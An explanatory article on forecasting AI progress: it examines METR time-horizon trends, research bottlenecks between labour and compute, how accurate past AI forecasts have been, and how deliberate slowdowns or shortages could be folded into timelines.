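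Forecasters can reply that they don't need equal units to predict a date. If the milestone is a horizon of 32 hours and the doublings continue, the invented models reach it in year 5 on every scale, because rescaling moves the target along with the points. The scale does affect which line a forecaster chooses to extend. Someone who expected another eight hours every year would predict year 6. Results from later models would show which line predicted better, without anyone deciding what "true" capability is.

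This reply works for dates but not for claims about speed. The estimate that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before is the ratio of two slopes on an index. If a recent point on that index represents only three-quarters as much improvement as an earlier one, the real ratio is about 1.4, which is well within METR's range of estimates.

Researchers could check whether the tests produced the 2024 acceleration by running old and new models on one fixed set of tasks. Whether the trend extends to longer tasks is a separate question. Nguyen and Fithian's fitted curves predicted held-out results better than METR's standard method did. The same analysis of METR's November tasks could show whether going from a week to a month is a bigger step than going from a day to a week.

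### From checkable tasks to judgement

Most of the measured trends come from tasks that a computer can mark, and these tasks also suit reinforcement learning. Newsroom America explains that reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as when a researcher chooses a new direction. The skills on the charts may therefore be the easiest to train, and a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) also needs others.

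In METR's November update, Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that require judgement and are relevant to automating AI research. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

However, models have become better at designing evaluations. METR rates Opus 5.5 and other recent models "borderline above the bar", and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". METR's staff found none of the designs useful, so a design can presumably meet the bar without being useful to them. Two ratings of models a year apart aren't enough to establish a trend, and Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

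The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, a well-known alternative to *AI 2027*. He welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations. He told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and that much more work is needed to understand why and by how much.

METR's *June 2026 progress report* described a similar gap. Agents could recreate complex programs in a different programming language without seeing the original code, a task that would take a person weeks. They were much weaker on challenges that required strategic judgement, stealth or an understanding of what an adversary would do.

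Judgement matters in ordinary programming too. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), agents worked on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. After reading through the tasks, METR was confident that the agents had all the information they needed. It found that their code often worked but was not usable as it was, because of problems with testing, formatting or general quality. The sample was small and the agents date from early 2025, so the result is better evidence that automatic scores overstate what AI can do than of the size of the overstatement today.

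The best evidence that AI can do more than routine work comes from mathematics. In May 2026, one of OpenAI's models disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, as the company's *Milestone* page records. The conjecture concerned the unit distance problem, which is to find how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had worked on it for 80 years. By the autumn, AI had also solved a Millennium Prize problem. These results are hard to explain as repetition of familiar methods.

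A mathematician or a computer program can check these proofs line by line, though. People had also already posed the problems and agreed that they were worth solving. By contrast, a researcher who picks the wrong problem may not find out for years.

But only the finished proof is easy to check. While searching for a proof, the model has to choose which approaches to pursue based on how promising they are, which resembles research taste. AI research also often ends in a measurable result, such as a lower training loss or a faster program. Measuring it can take much longer than checking a proof, because some ideas only show their value in a large training run. The results in mathematics therefore seem to be fairly good evidence that AI could learn to do AI research, where companies can build many of the checks themselves. They are weaker evidence about Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which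 would also have to excel at work where experts disagree about what a good result is.

Repeating METR's judgement tasks on each new model would largely settle whether judgement is improving as fast as coding, especially if the graders didn't know whether a person or an AI had done the work. If judgement starts from a lower level but improves at the same rate, forecasters can add a fixed delay to their dates. If it improves more slowly, the delay grows with every year of the forecast. Kwa and colleagues found in 2025 that models improved at similar rates on messy and clean tasks, which suggests a fixed delay, but a program scored both kinds of task, so the result may not apply to judgement.

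### When labour is plentiful and chips are not

Even without a wider shortage of chips or electricity, a company's AI could do the work of thousands of extra researchers but spend most of its time waiting for computing power to run experiments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September account of how its researchers use AI, reports that they write more code and run more experiments, but warns that overall progress probably won't increase as fast as either, because research has many potential bottlenecks.

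How much this matters depends on how well labour can replace chips. The Cobb-Douglas formula used for the estimates of Anthropic's speed-up is fairly optimistic, because extra labour can keep raising research effort without limit even if the stock of chips stays the same. Someone who expects a strong bottleneck could use this formula instead, with both inputs starting at 1:

research effort = 2 ÷ (1 ÷ labour + 1 ÷ chips)

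With unlimited labour, 1 ÷ labour falls to zero. If chips stay at 1, research effort can never more than double. A milder version has a limit of four times the original effort:

research effort = 4 ÷ (1 ÷ √labour + 1 ÷ √chips)²

| Labour, with the same chips | Cobb-Douglas | Mild bottleneck | Strong bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |
| 4 times | 2.0 times | 1.8 times | 1.6 times |
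| 10 times | 3.2 times | 2.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 3.3 times | 2.0 times |
| Unlimited | No limit | 4 times | 2 times |

The formulas give similar results while AI adds only a little labour, so early experience gives little evidence for choosing between them. With 100 times as much labour, the first formula gives five times as much research effort as the last.

Anthropic's speed-up may already be large enough to rule out the strong bottleneck. Doubling research effort would make overall progress 1.5 times as fast if algorithms supplied half of earlier progress, and 1.67 times as fast if they supplied two-thirds. METR's estimates imply progress 1.7 times as fast, which is above both limits.

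Tom Davidson reaches a similar conclusion less formally. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he writes that a twofold speed-up rules out the strong bottlenecks that some economists have endorsed, but not bottlenecks that start to matter a bit later, which he always considered the most plausible kind. The argument assumes that only labour grew faster than before. If Anthropic also gave its researchers extra computing power for experiments, as Tadepalli suspects, strong bottlenecks could still exist.

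Ege Erdil's position is closer to the mild version than to the strong one. He accepts that the feedback loop could speed up research a great deal before it fades, but he thinks the evidence is too weak to expect such a speedup.

People who expect a self-reinforcing loop think better AI would also make better use of the chips it has. It could choose more informative experiments, stop failing ones earlier and learn more from small tests, as the AI Futures Model assumes. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz sees no clear bottleneck but accepts that one could appear.

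Davidson divides the loop into three stages, which helps to locate the disagreement:

| Stage | How Davidson's view changed after METR's report |
|---|---|
| More capable AI supplies more research labour | Much stronger than expected |
| More labour produces more total research effort | Stronger than expected, but computing power could still limit it |
| More research effort produces more capable AI | A little stronger than expected |

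The last stage gained a little because progress had sped up partly for reasons other than extra effort, for example when reinforcement learning made improvements easier to find. The first and last stages trade off against each other, because someone who doubts that AI caused the recent speed-up should conclude that the same research effort now produces more progress than it used to.

Davidson also raises a possible bottleneck that the formulas leave out. Some algorithms may only work, or only show their advantage, in very large training runs. Researchers, however clever, couldn't discover these through small experiments and would have to wait for more chips. METR could foresee no bottlenecks, which is some evidence against this.

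Davidson now expects full automation of AI research much sooner, but has raised the estimated chance of an intelligence explosion only moderately and thinks it "could go either way". A computing bottleneck could therefore delay TED-AI or superintelligence considerably, even if SAR still arrives fairly early. Even without an explosion, Davidson expects automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast.

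The next increase in labour should provide better evidence of how strong the bottleneck is than the last one did. Going from four to ten times the original labour raises research effort by 58% under Cobb-Douglas, 30% with a mild bottleneck and 14% with a strong one. An AI company could look for this difference by recording how productive its researchers are, how much computing power each has for experiments and how fast its algorithms improve. Outsiders could do the same only if the company published all three measurements.

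### The last stretch of the job

A researcher's job includes many kinds of work, and an average score can hide the kinds AI can't do. In November, OpenAI published figures on how its agents handle tasks from its own staff. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

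When a project needs several kinds of work, an AI agent's weakest skill can limit its success the most. Suppose a project requires one training-run check and one piece of inference code, with no retries or help, and the agent completes both about 20% of the time. Perfecting its checks would raise that only to 25%, because it would still get the code right only a quarter of the time. If it instead got the code right 75% of the time, it would complete the project 59% of the time. Extrapolating from a benchmark that improves mainly because models get better at what they already do well would therefore give too early a date for automating the project.

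Many jobs also depend on context that no test supplies. The journalist Timothy Lee points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that tasks at work are often connected to other tasks and involve other people. It may be unclear what needs doing, the goal may change along the way, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is any good. Lee expects these complications to matter more as AI takes on projects lasting weeks or months. Work on such projects is hard to test because employers struggle to judge it even when people do it. Even for a well-defined 160-hour task, METR would pay at least $8,000 for one timed human attempt, at its minimum rate of $50 an hour.

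Naam gives the largest estimate of the gap between test results and real work. One of Naam's comparisons put METR-based horizons at 33 times OpenAI's internal one. Another, using the best model of 1 September, gives a METR-based horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure. That gap is about seven doublings, or just over two years if horizons double every 3.6 months. The smaller ratio is probably fairer, since the larger one may compare a stronger model with weaker ones.

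Naam discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible. For example, a researcher might ask an agent to fix a method that can't work. If 15% of tasks are impossible, the agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% success overall. With the success curve that METR found on its own tasks, that alone would make the horizon about five times shorter, which would account for a good part of a 33-fold gap, but not all of it.

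The main reply to the last-stretch argument is that companies can change the work to suit the AI. They can write down knowledge that was only in people's heads, break projects into parts that are easier to check, and let agents retry failed tasks. If an agent succeeds on 25% of attempts and each attempt is independent, ten attempts give a 94% chance of at least one success. However, someone or something has to recognise the successful attempt, and attempts by the same model often aren't independent. GPT-5, for example, failed every attempt at about a third of METR's tasks of around two hours.

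People can also do what the AI can't, which makes the argument weaker for some milestones than for others. An Automated Coder only has to be worth more to the company than its human engineers, and could still leave plenty of difficult work to other staff. SAR is stricter, because the company must prefer its automated researchers even when they work alone, with no one to notice that an agent has misunderstood the goal. TED-AI must close almost every remaining gap.

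OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. The company reports strong progress towards an automated researcher by March 2028. Reaching that milestone will depend largely on how quickly AI can take over the decisions people still make, and the length of the tasks it completes is only indirect evidence of that.

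Companies could measure this directly by recording how often a person has to step in during complete projects, and why. If every kind of intervention becomes rarer, the milestone may be close. If routine corrections disappear but people keep having to change the goal or reject the conclusions, it could still be far off. The *State of AI Report* predicted a contest between an AI team and human-led research, which would be an even better test because the AI team would have to choose its own agenda.

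## How accurate have earlier forecasts been?

Forecasts of AGI can't be scored yet, but the dates of many smaller forecasts have passed. Since early 2025, most forecasts of benchmark scores and AI companies' revenue have turned out too low. Predictions that AI would soon take over coding or office work mostly set too early a date, as did the best-known forecasts from AI's first decades.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

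In October 2026, Todd scored earlier forecasts and found that almost everyone except company leaders had predicted progress that was too slow. The scoring includes Todd's own forecasts for the LEAP panel. Two of the panel's questions concern FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
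| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: about 3 hours by the end of 2026. Todd: 6 hours | About 3 hours by spring 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
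| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd was more optimistic about AI than most of the panel. On the hard version of LiveCodeBench Pro, LEAP's median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's problems soon after the survey closed. The benchmark's problems keep changing, which may be why this result differs from Todd's 53%. On either figure, AI progress was years ahead of the median expert's forecast.

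As a rule of thumb, Todd suggests expecting something in six to 18 months if company leaders said it would happen in six.

Scoring the forecasts in October 2026 makes forecasters seem to have underestimated progress more than they may have. Progress could already have passed the level forecast for the end of the year, but an overestimate couldn't be confirmed until the year ended. For example, Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may still turn out too high.

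An earlier survey, whose questions all had the same deadline, gave a more balanced result. Around the start of 2025, 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of that year. Most came from the audience of AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, and half of the respondents expected machines to beat human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results. The starting benchmark scores below include those of o3, which OpenAI announced while the survey was open.

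| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
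| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

These forecasters predicted most of the 2025 benchmark scores fairly well but did much worse on revenue. The survey's starting figure was a few months old, and the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents would have been too low even from the right starting point, because they expected revenue to double or triple and it grew 4.8-fold.

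Forecasters had made different mistakes a few years before. An analysis on Open Philanthropy's website of an earlier Metaculus tournament found that they had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. The direction of past errors is therefore an unreliable guide to the direction of future ones, at least for economic measures.

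### Two mistakes behind the slow forecasts

Todd blames two mistakes for the forecasts that underestimated progress. The first was expecting progress to slow towards its pre-2024 rate. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the two trends, but progress stayed on the faster one.

LEAP's panel seems to have made the same mistake more than a year later. The longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the panel's eighth survey opened on 20 April 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That is 1.2 doublings in just over eight months, or one every seven months, which was METR's original trend. The 4.3-month doubling time that METR had published in January would have given 5.8 hours, close to Todd's forecast of six. On 8 May, while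 the survey was still open, METR published a horizon of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

The same experts gave 2030 as their median for an 80% horizon of eight hours. Superforecasters said 2028 and the public 2037. Even on the seven-month trend, the horizon would grow from 1.5 hours to eight by September 2027, so the experts must have expected growth to slow.

The second mistake was underestimating progress near the bottom of a benchmark's scale. Equal amounts of progress tend to multiply the odds of success by the same factor, so going from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as going from 10% to 18%. A forecaster who counts percentage points instead might expect the same progress to take a model from 10% to only 12%. If a model starts at 2% and its odds double every two months, it will score 57% after a year, whereas adding two percentage points every two months gives a forecast of 14%.

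On FrontierMath, this correction can help a lot or fail, depending on the starting score. The best score was 2% before o3 and about 41% at the end of 2025. Extending that growth in the odds for another nine months gives about 90% for September 2026, close to the actual 94%. Starting instead from o3's score of 24%, recorded within a few weeks of the 2% score, gives only 55%.

### How the authors of AI 2027 graded their scenario

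*AI 2027* contained enough numerical predictions for its authors to check it against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) use a pace-of-progress multiplier. A value of 1 means that progress is as fast as in the scenario, and 0.5 means that it is half as fast.

A simple version of the multiplier divides the time the scenario allowed for a change by the time it took:

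multiplier = predicted time ÷ actual time

OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. In the scenario, valuations reached $500 billion in June, two months later. OpenAI reached that figure in October, after six months, so the multiplier is 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33.

If a measure hasn't reached its target, the grader can compare the actual gain with the predicted one instead. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, a gain of 13 points. The actual gain was 2.5 points, about a fifth of the prediction. OpenAI's revenue, by contrast, reached about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

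In February 2026 the authors estimated that overall progress was about 65% as fast as they had predicted. They averaged within categories first, because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power and would have dominated the result. A plain average of all 15 gave 75%. The grade for METR's 80% time horizon depended on which prediction they used. The horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical fast run of their 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error.

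The multiplier can also be turned into a date:

new date = publication date + (scenario date − publication date) ÷ multiplier

The scenario reaches superintelligence around the end of 2027, about 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, superintelligence would take about 50 months and arrive in mid-2029. At 75%, it would arrive in December 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly, so in February they put the date for the 65% pace later, in mid-2030.

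In July a preliminary update raised the estimated pace to about 75%, and in August the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gave a range of 70–90%. Part of the rise may come from a change in which predictions were graded, since the August version dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the poor result on SWE-bench, and some of the predictions about computing power.

The largest error in August concerned public attention to AI, which had not risen in the survey the authors chose. They thought they should perhaps have picked a different measure, since AI seemed much more prominent to them. A reader replied that their impression was biased by the kind of people they hear from. One author agreed that readers should trust the survey more than the authors' impressions, but pointed out that public attention doesn't speed up AI progress, so it probably shouldn't affect the forecast dates.

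The scenario's politics and competition have matched events less well than its technology. The authors imagined a leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but in February they put the real lead at zero to two months. In the scenario, China merges its AI projects into one national effort, but as far as the authors knew, it had not done so by August.

How much AI speeds up research is the most important measure for forecasting a Superhuman AI Researcher, and also the hardest to grade. In February it scored 17%. When the blog Second Thoughts drew attention to this figure, one of the scenario's authors replied that it was low mostly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025. In November, Lifland and colleagues used METR's report to estimate that the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. This shift from far behind to ahead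 in nine months reflects changes in the estimates as much as changes in AI.

The authors have an interest in a good grade, and they chose which measures to drop. But they published their predictions in advance and reported several bad misses. *AI 2027* was also meant to be a fast scenario, so its authors should have expected a pace somewhat below 1.

### Testing the seven-month trend

METR's March 2025 forecast allows a direct test of extrapolation. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 minutes and doubling every seven months, the trend implied this 50% horizon for April 2026, 13 months later:

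50 minutes × 2^(13 ÷ 7) ≈ 181 minutes

The seven-month trend implied a horizon of three hours, but METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, more than five times as long. On that trend, a 16-hour horizon would have arrived in September 2027, so little more than a year after the forecast was made, it was 17 months too late.

Measurement uncertainty is too small to explain the miss. The lower end of METR's 95% interval was 8.5 hours, still nearly three times the forecast. METR had also changed its task suite, which raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55%. Adjusting the 16-hour estimate for a similar effect leaves about 10 hours.

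| Doubling time | Period it describes | Implied horizon in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Since 2019 | 3 hours |
| 4.3 months | Since 2023 | 7 hours |
| 2.9 months | Since 2024 | 19 hours |

Only the first row is a fair test, because METR published the other two doubling times in January 2026, after most of the growth had happened. Kwa and colleagues noted in March 2025 that growth might have sped up, but they had only about a year of data on the faster trend.

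Exponential growth continued, and a forecaster who assumed that horizons would level off at an hour or two would have done worse than one who used the seven-month trend. That trend was too slow because it averaged growth over six years, and growth had recently sped up. Forecasters who chose a faster rate came closer. The AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser predicted in 2025 that models would work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026, according to *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of graded forecasts. Ryan Greenblatt expected horizons to double about every 170 days and reach two weeks around the start of 2028. That now looks too slow as well, since the newest models have reportedly reached about a week already.

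An older and more elaborate forecast failed in a similar way. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra used comparisons with biology to estimate when companies could afford enough computation to train a transformative AI. A reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a later review by Scott Alexander, which found that Cotra had been close on companies' spending and the price of computation but had greatly underestimated how fast algorithms would improve, at 30% a year rather than 200%. Over five years, algorithms become 3.7 times as efficient at the lower rate and 243 times as efficient at the higher one. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of one fairly easy image recognition task, and had said that algorithmic progress was the least certain part of the estimate.

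### The mathematics that almost nobody expected

AI Impacts has asked researchers when AI could solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that the answer in the 2023 survey was 27 years, or about 2050. Todd reports a median of about 2054 in December 2024, when the survey reached more than 1,000 researchers.

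In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations that describe how fluids flow. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

The wording of the question makes the error slightly larger. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) counts a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to. By that standard, solving such a problem was feasible some time before September 2026. Each task had only about 250 estimates, because each researcher answered questions about four of the 39, but the small sample can't explain an error of 24 years.

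Professional and amateur forecasters also expected a longer wait. LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance of AI solving or substantially helping to solve such a problem by 2040. The 17 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) gave a median date of December 2035, though that question also requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal, which takes longer. Todd, who expected a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new ideas, gave a 7% chance by December 2027.

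A few people expected the breakthrough early. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted in July 2025 that AI would soon produce world-class mathematicians, which Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy". Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. His forecast was about nine months too early, a much smaller error than the surveyed researchers made.

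### Predictions that came too early

*2025 in AI predictions* found that most of the forecasts it graded overestimated AI. In 2024 Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. The programmer Victor Taelin was willing to bet up to $100,000 that AGI would arrive by the end of 2025, defining it as AI that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as competently as Taelin. Another forecaster expected Manus, an AI agent, to replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. One caveat in the collection is that people who make striking short-term predictions are more likely to be optimists.

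AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five forecasts by September 2026 and counted four as misses. The misses included Musk's prediction, as well as Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The only success was Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The website aims to record the "loudest" predictions, so one in five isn't a fair estimate of how often AI forecasts come true.

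Dario Amodei's prediction about code fits Todd's rule of thumb. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and both collections count this as a miss. Claude wrote over 90% of the code at Anthropic in September 2026, 18 months after the prediction. Whether that counts in the forecast's favor depends on whose code he meant and whether the share of code is a good measure of the work AI does.

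Leading researchers made much larger errors in AI's first decades. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) quotes Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who said in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within 20 years. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, predicted that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years.

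Most of these early forecasts were not based on a measured trend, so they are poor evidence of how well extrapolation works. The roboticist Hans Moravec's was an exception. He argued in 1988 that the exponential growth of computing power would lead to humanlike abilities by around 2010. According to the archive, hardware improved as he expected, but the abilities did not follow. A forecaster who extends the Epoch Capabilities Index today could be wrong in the same way if they misjudge the score a milestone requires. However, today's measures are more directly related to the milestone than Moravec's was, because they track what AI can do and not only how fast its chips are.

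The archive lists only failed and undecided predictions, so it can't show how often forecasts succeed. It also omits people who said something would take much longer than it did, such as the AI researchers AI Impacts asked about mathematics.

### From benchmark forecasts to AGI forecasts

In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to beat human workers at every task by 2030 predicted recent benchmark results about as accurately as people who expected it later. Those with later dates did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance, so the results give little reason to trust one group's AGI dates over the other's.

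Epoch AI points out that two people can expect the same benchmark scores and disagree about how much those scores matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both expect AI to take four years to master the kinds of task that benchmarks cover, but one expects AGI a year after that and the other 16 years after. If AI masters those tasks in two years, the first forecast for AGI falls from five years to three, and the second from 20 to 18. Correcting their shared error about benchmarks still leaves them 15 years apart. Epoch AI gives Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil as a real example.

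The resolved questions also provide less evidence than the same number of independent questions would, because forecasts on them tend to be right or wrong together. Scores on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, and METR's time horizon, all rose partly because reasoning models improved. Suppose five results each favour a fast view over a slow one by two to one. Together they would favour the fast view by 32 to one if they were independent, but by little more than two to one if a single unexpected improvement caused all five.

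In a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The questions covered pandemics, nuclear war and climate change as well as AI, so the results are only a rough guide to skill at forecasting AI.

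Most long-range forecasts are still unresolved. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) graded Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, which predicted AGI by 2027. Of its eight main predictions, three were on track, one was wrong, two were open and two were too early to grade. A prediction that is on track can still fail in its last year, as the last-stretch argument about automating a job suggests.

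Comparing successive surveys is another way to check a forecast before its date. In AI Impacts' surveys, the date given a 50% chance for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The date for the full automation of every occupation moved from 2164 to 2116. Shifts that large in about a year suggest that the long-range dates were poorly grounded. The date for the mathematics question moved later in the next survey, from about 2050 to 2054, less than two years before AI solved a Millennium Prize problem.

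## How could laws, company decisions and shortages be built into a timeline?

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Over the next four weeks, Anthropic disclosed that it had postponed a training run, three members of Congress published a draft law that could limit how fast AI improves, and a California senator introduced a bill to restrict AI research from April 2027. To predict when SAR will arrive without that assumption, a forecaster has to estimate how likely such decisions are to take effect and how long they would delay SAR.

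The condition covers only deliberate slowdowns. A war that cuts off the chip supply isn't one, so the forecast should already allow for it, and adding a delay for such a war would count it twice.

The word "substantial" is harder to apply. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives Kokotajlo's median for SAR as May 2027, and a six-week delay would move it only to mid-2027. Forecasters could avoid the ambiguity by setting a threshold, such as a three-month delay at the leading company.

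### Weighing forecasts with and without a slowdown

One way to remove the condition is to make two forecasts, one with a slowdown and one without, and weigh them by how likely a slowdown is:

overall chance = (chance of no slowdown × chance of the milestone without one) + (chance of a slowdown × chance of the milestone with one)

Suppose a milestone has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and a slowdown has a 20% chance of happening:

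(0.8 × 60%) + (0.2 × 10%) = 50%

Each ten-point increase in the chance of a slowdown lowers the milestone's overall chance by five points, so a 50% chance of a slowdown gives 35%. The calculation can also include events that speed AI up. For example, governments might fund a race, which would raise the milestone's chance to 75%. If the chance of that is 10% and the chance of a slowdown is still 20%, the overall chance rises from 50% to 51.5%.

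The slowdown also has to start in time, since a law that takes effect in 2028 can't delay something that happens in 2027. So the same person might reasonably give a 40% chance of serious limits on AI by the end of 2028 but only 15% by the middle of 2027.

### Adding a range of delays

A slowdown is more likely to postpone a milestone than to prevent it. A forecaster can therefore start with a distribution of dates that assumes no slowdown and add a range of possible delays. In an invented example, the forecaster assigns a 50% chance to no delay, 30% to a six-month delay and 20% to a one-year delay.

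| Milestone reached by the end of | Without a slowdown | With possible delays |
|---|---|---|
| June 2027 | 40% | 20% |
| December 2027 | 60% | 42% |
| June 2028 | 70% | 61% |
| December 2028 | 78% | 72% |

If the delay is six months, AI reaches the milestone by December 2027 only if it would otherwise have done so by June. The 42% is therefore (0.5 × 60%) + (0.3 × 40%). The median moves from about the end of September 2027 to the middle of March 2028. The chance of reaching the milestone falls by 18 points for the end of 2027 but by only six for the end of 2028.

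A company's pause can delay a milestone by less time than the pause lasts. If the leading company pauses for six months and a rival is three months behind, the rival reaches the milestone first, only three months later than the leader would have.

Chips also accumulate during a pause. The AI Futures Project warns in *How to pace the US frontier* that this unused computing power could make progress very fast once an international agreement ended. At the growth rates in Kwa's model, a company that stopped software progress for a year but kept buying chips would restart with 2.6 times as much computing power. It would have lost only the year's fivefold software gain, which would take about seven and a half months to make up once computing power and software were again growing at a combined 13-fold a year.

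### Slowing the inputs inside a model

Some laws and shortages would slow the growth of computing power instead of stopping work for a fixed time. Forecasters can model these by lowering the growth rate of inputs. The table starts from Kwa's growth rates and uses a hypothetical milestone that needs 1,000 times today's effective compute.

| Yearly growth in computing power | Yearly growth in software efficiency | Wait |
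|---|---|---|
| 2.6-fold | 5-fold | 32 months |
| 1.5-fold | 5-fold | 41 months |
| 1.5-fold | 3.5-fold | 50 months |
| None | 3-fold | 75 months |

In the second row, only the growth in computing power slows. In the third, software also improves more slowly because researchers have fewer chips for experiments, and this doubles the delay.

The AI Futures Project used its model to test two proposed rules. One would require companies to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research that they publish, leaving 5% for making AI more capable. The group assumed that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of computing power would, for the equivalent of 10% in total.

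Suppose the share of a company's computing power used to improve its models falls from half to 10%. If computing power grows 2.6-fold a year, making up this fivefold cut takes about 20 months. If the speed at which algorithms improve is proportional to the square root of computing power, it would also fall to 45% of its former level.

The other rule would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The group found that this rule slows progress less than the limits on computing power do at lower levels of capability, and more at higher levels. It would therefore probably add more time between SAR and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) than before SAR, so a forecaster shouldn't add the same delay to both dates.

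### Scenarios that branch

Scenarios can include events that are hard to express as a growth rate, such as an election or an invasion. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, began with 25 parameters that could change important decisions about AI. It kept the nine that seemed most independent of one another and defined each as a yes-or-no question. For example, the answer for "automated AI R&D" is yes if AI agents can make the whole research process at least three times as fast. METR's estimate for Anthropic is lower than that.

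Nine yes-or-no questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. The team discarded those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, it ruled out a US–China arms race in which AI research isn't automated. Ruling out one pair of answers like this removes 128 combinations. The team grouped the remaining combinations into about ten storylines and revised them with 20 outside experts. The storylines fall into five families, called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off.

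The team decided not to give likelihoods, so the scenarios alone don't produce a date. A forecaster could assign a probability and a date to each family of scenarios, then combine them as in the first method, with five branches instead of two.

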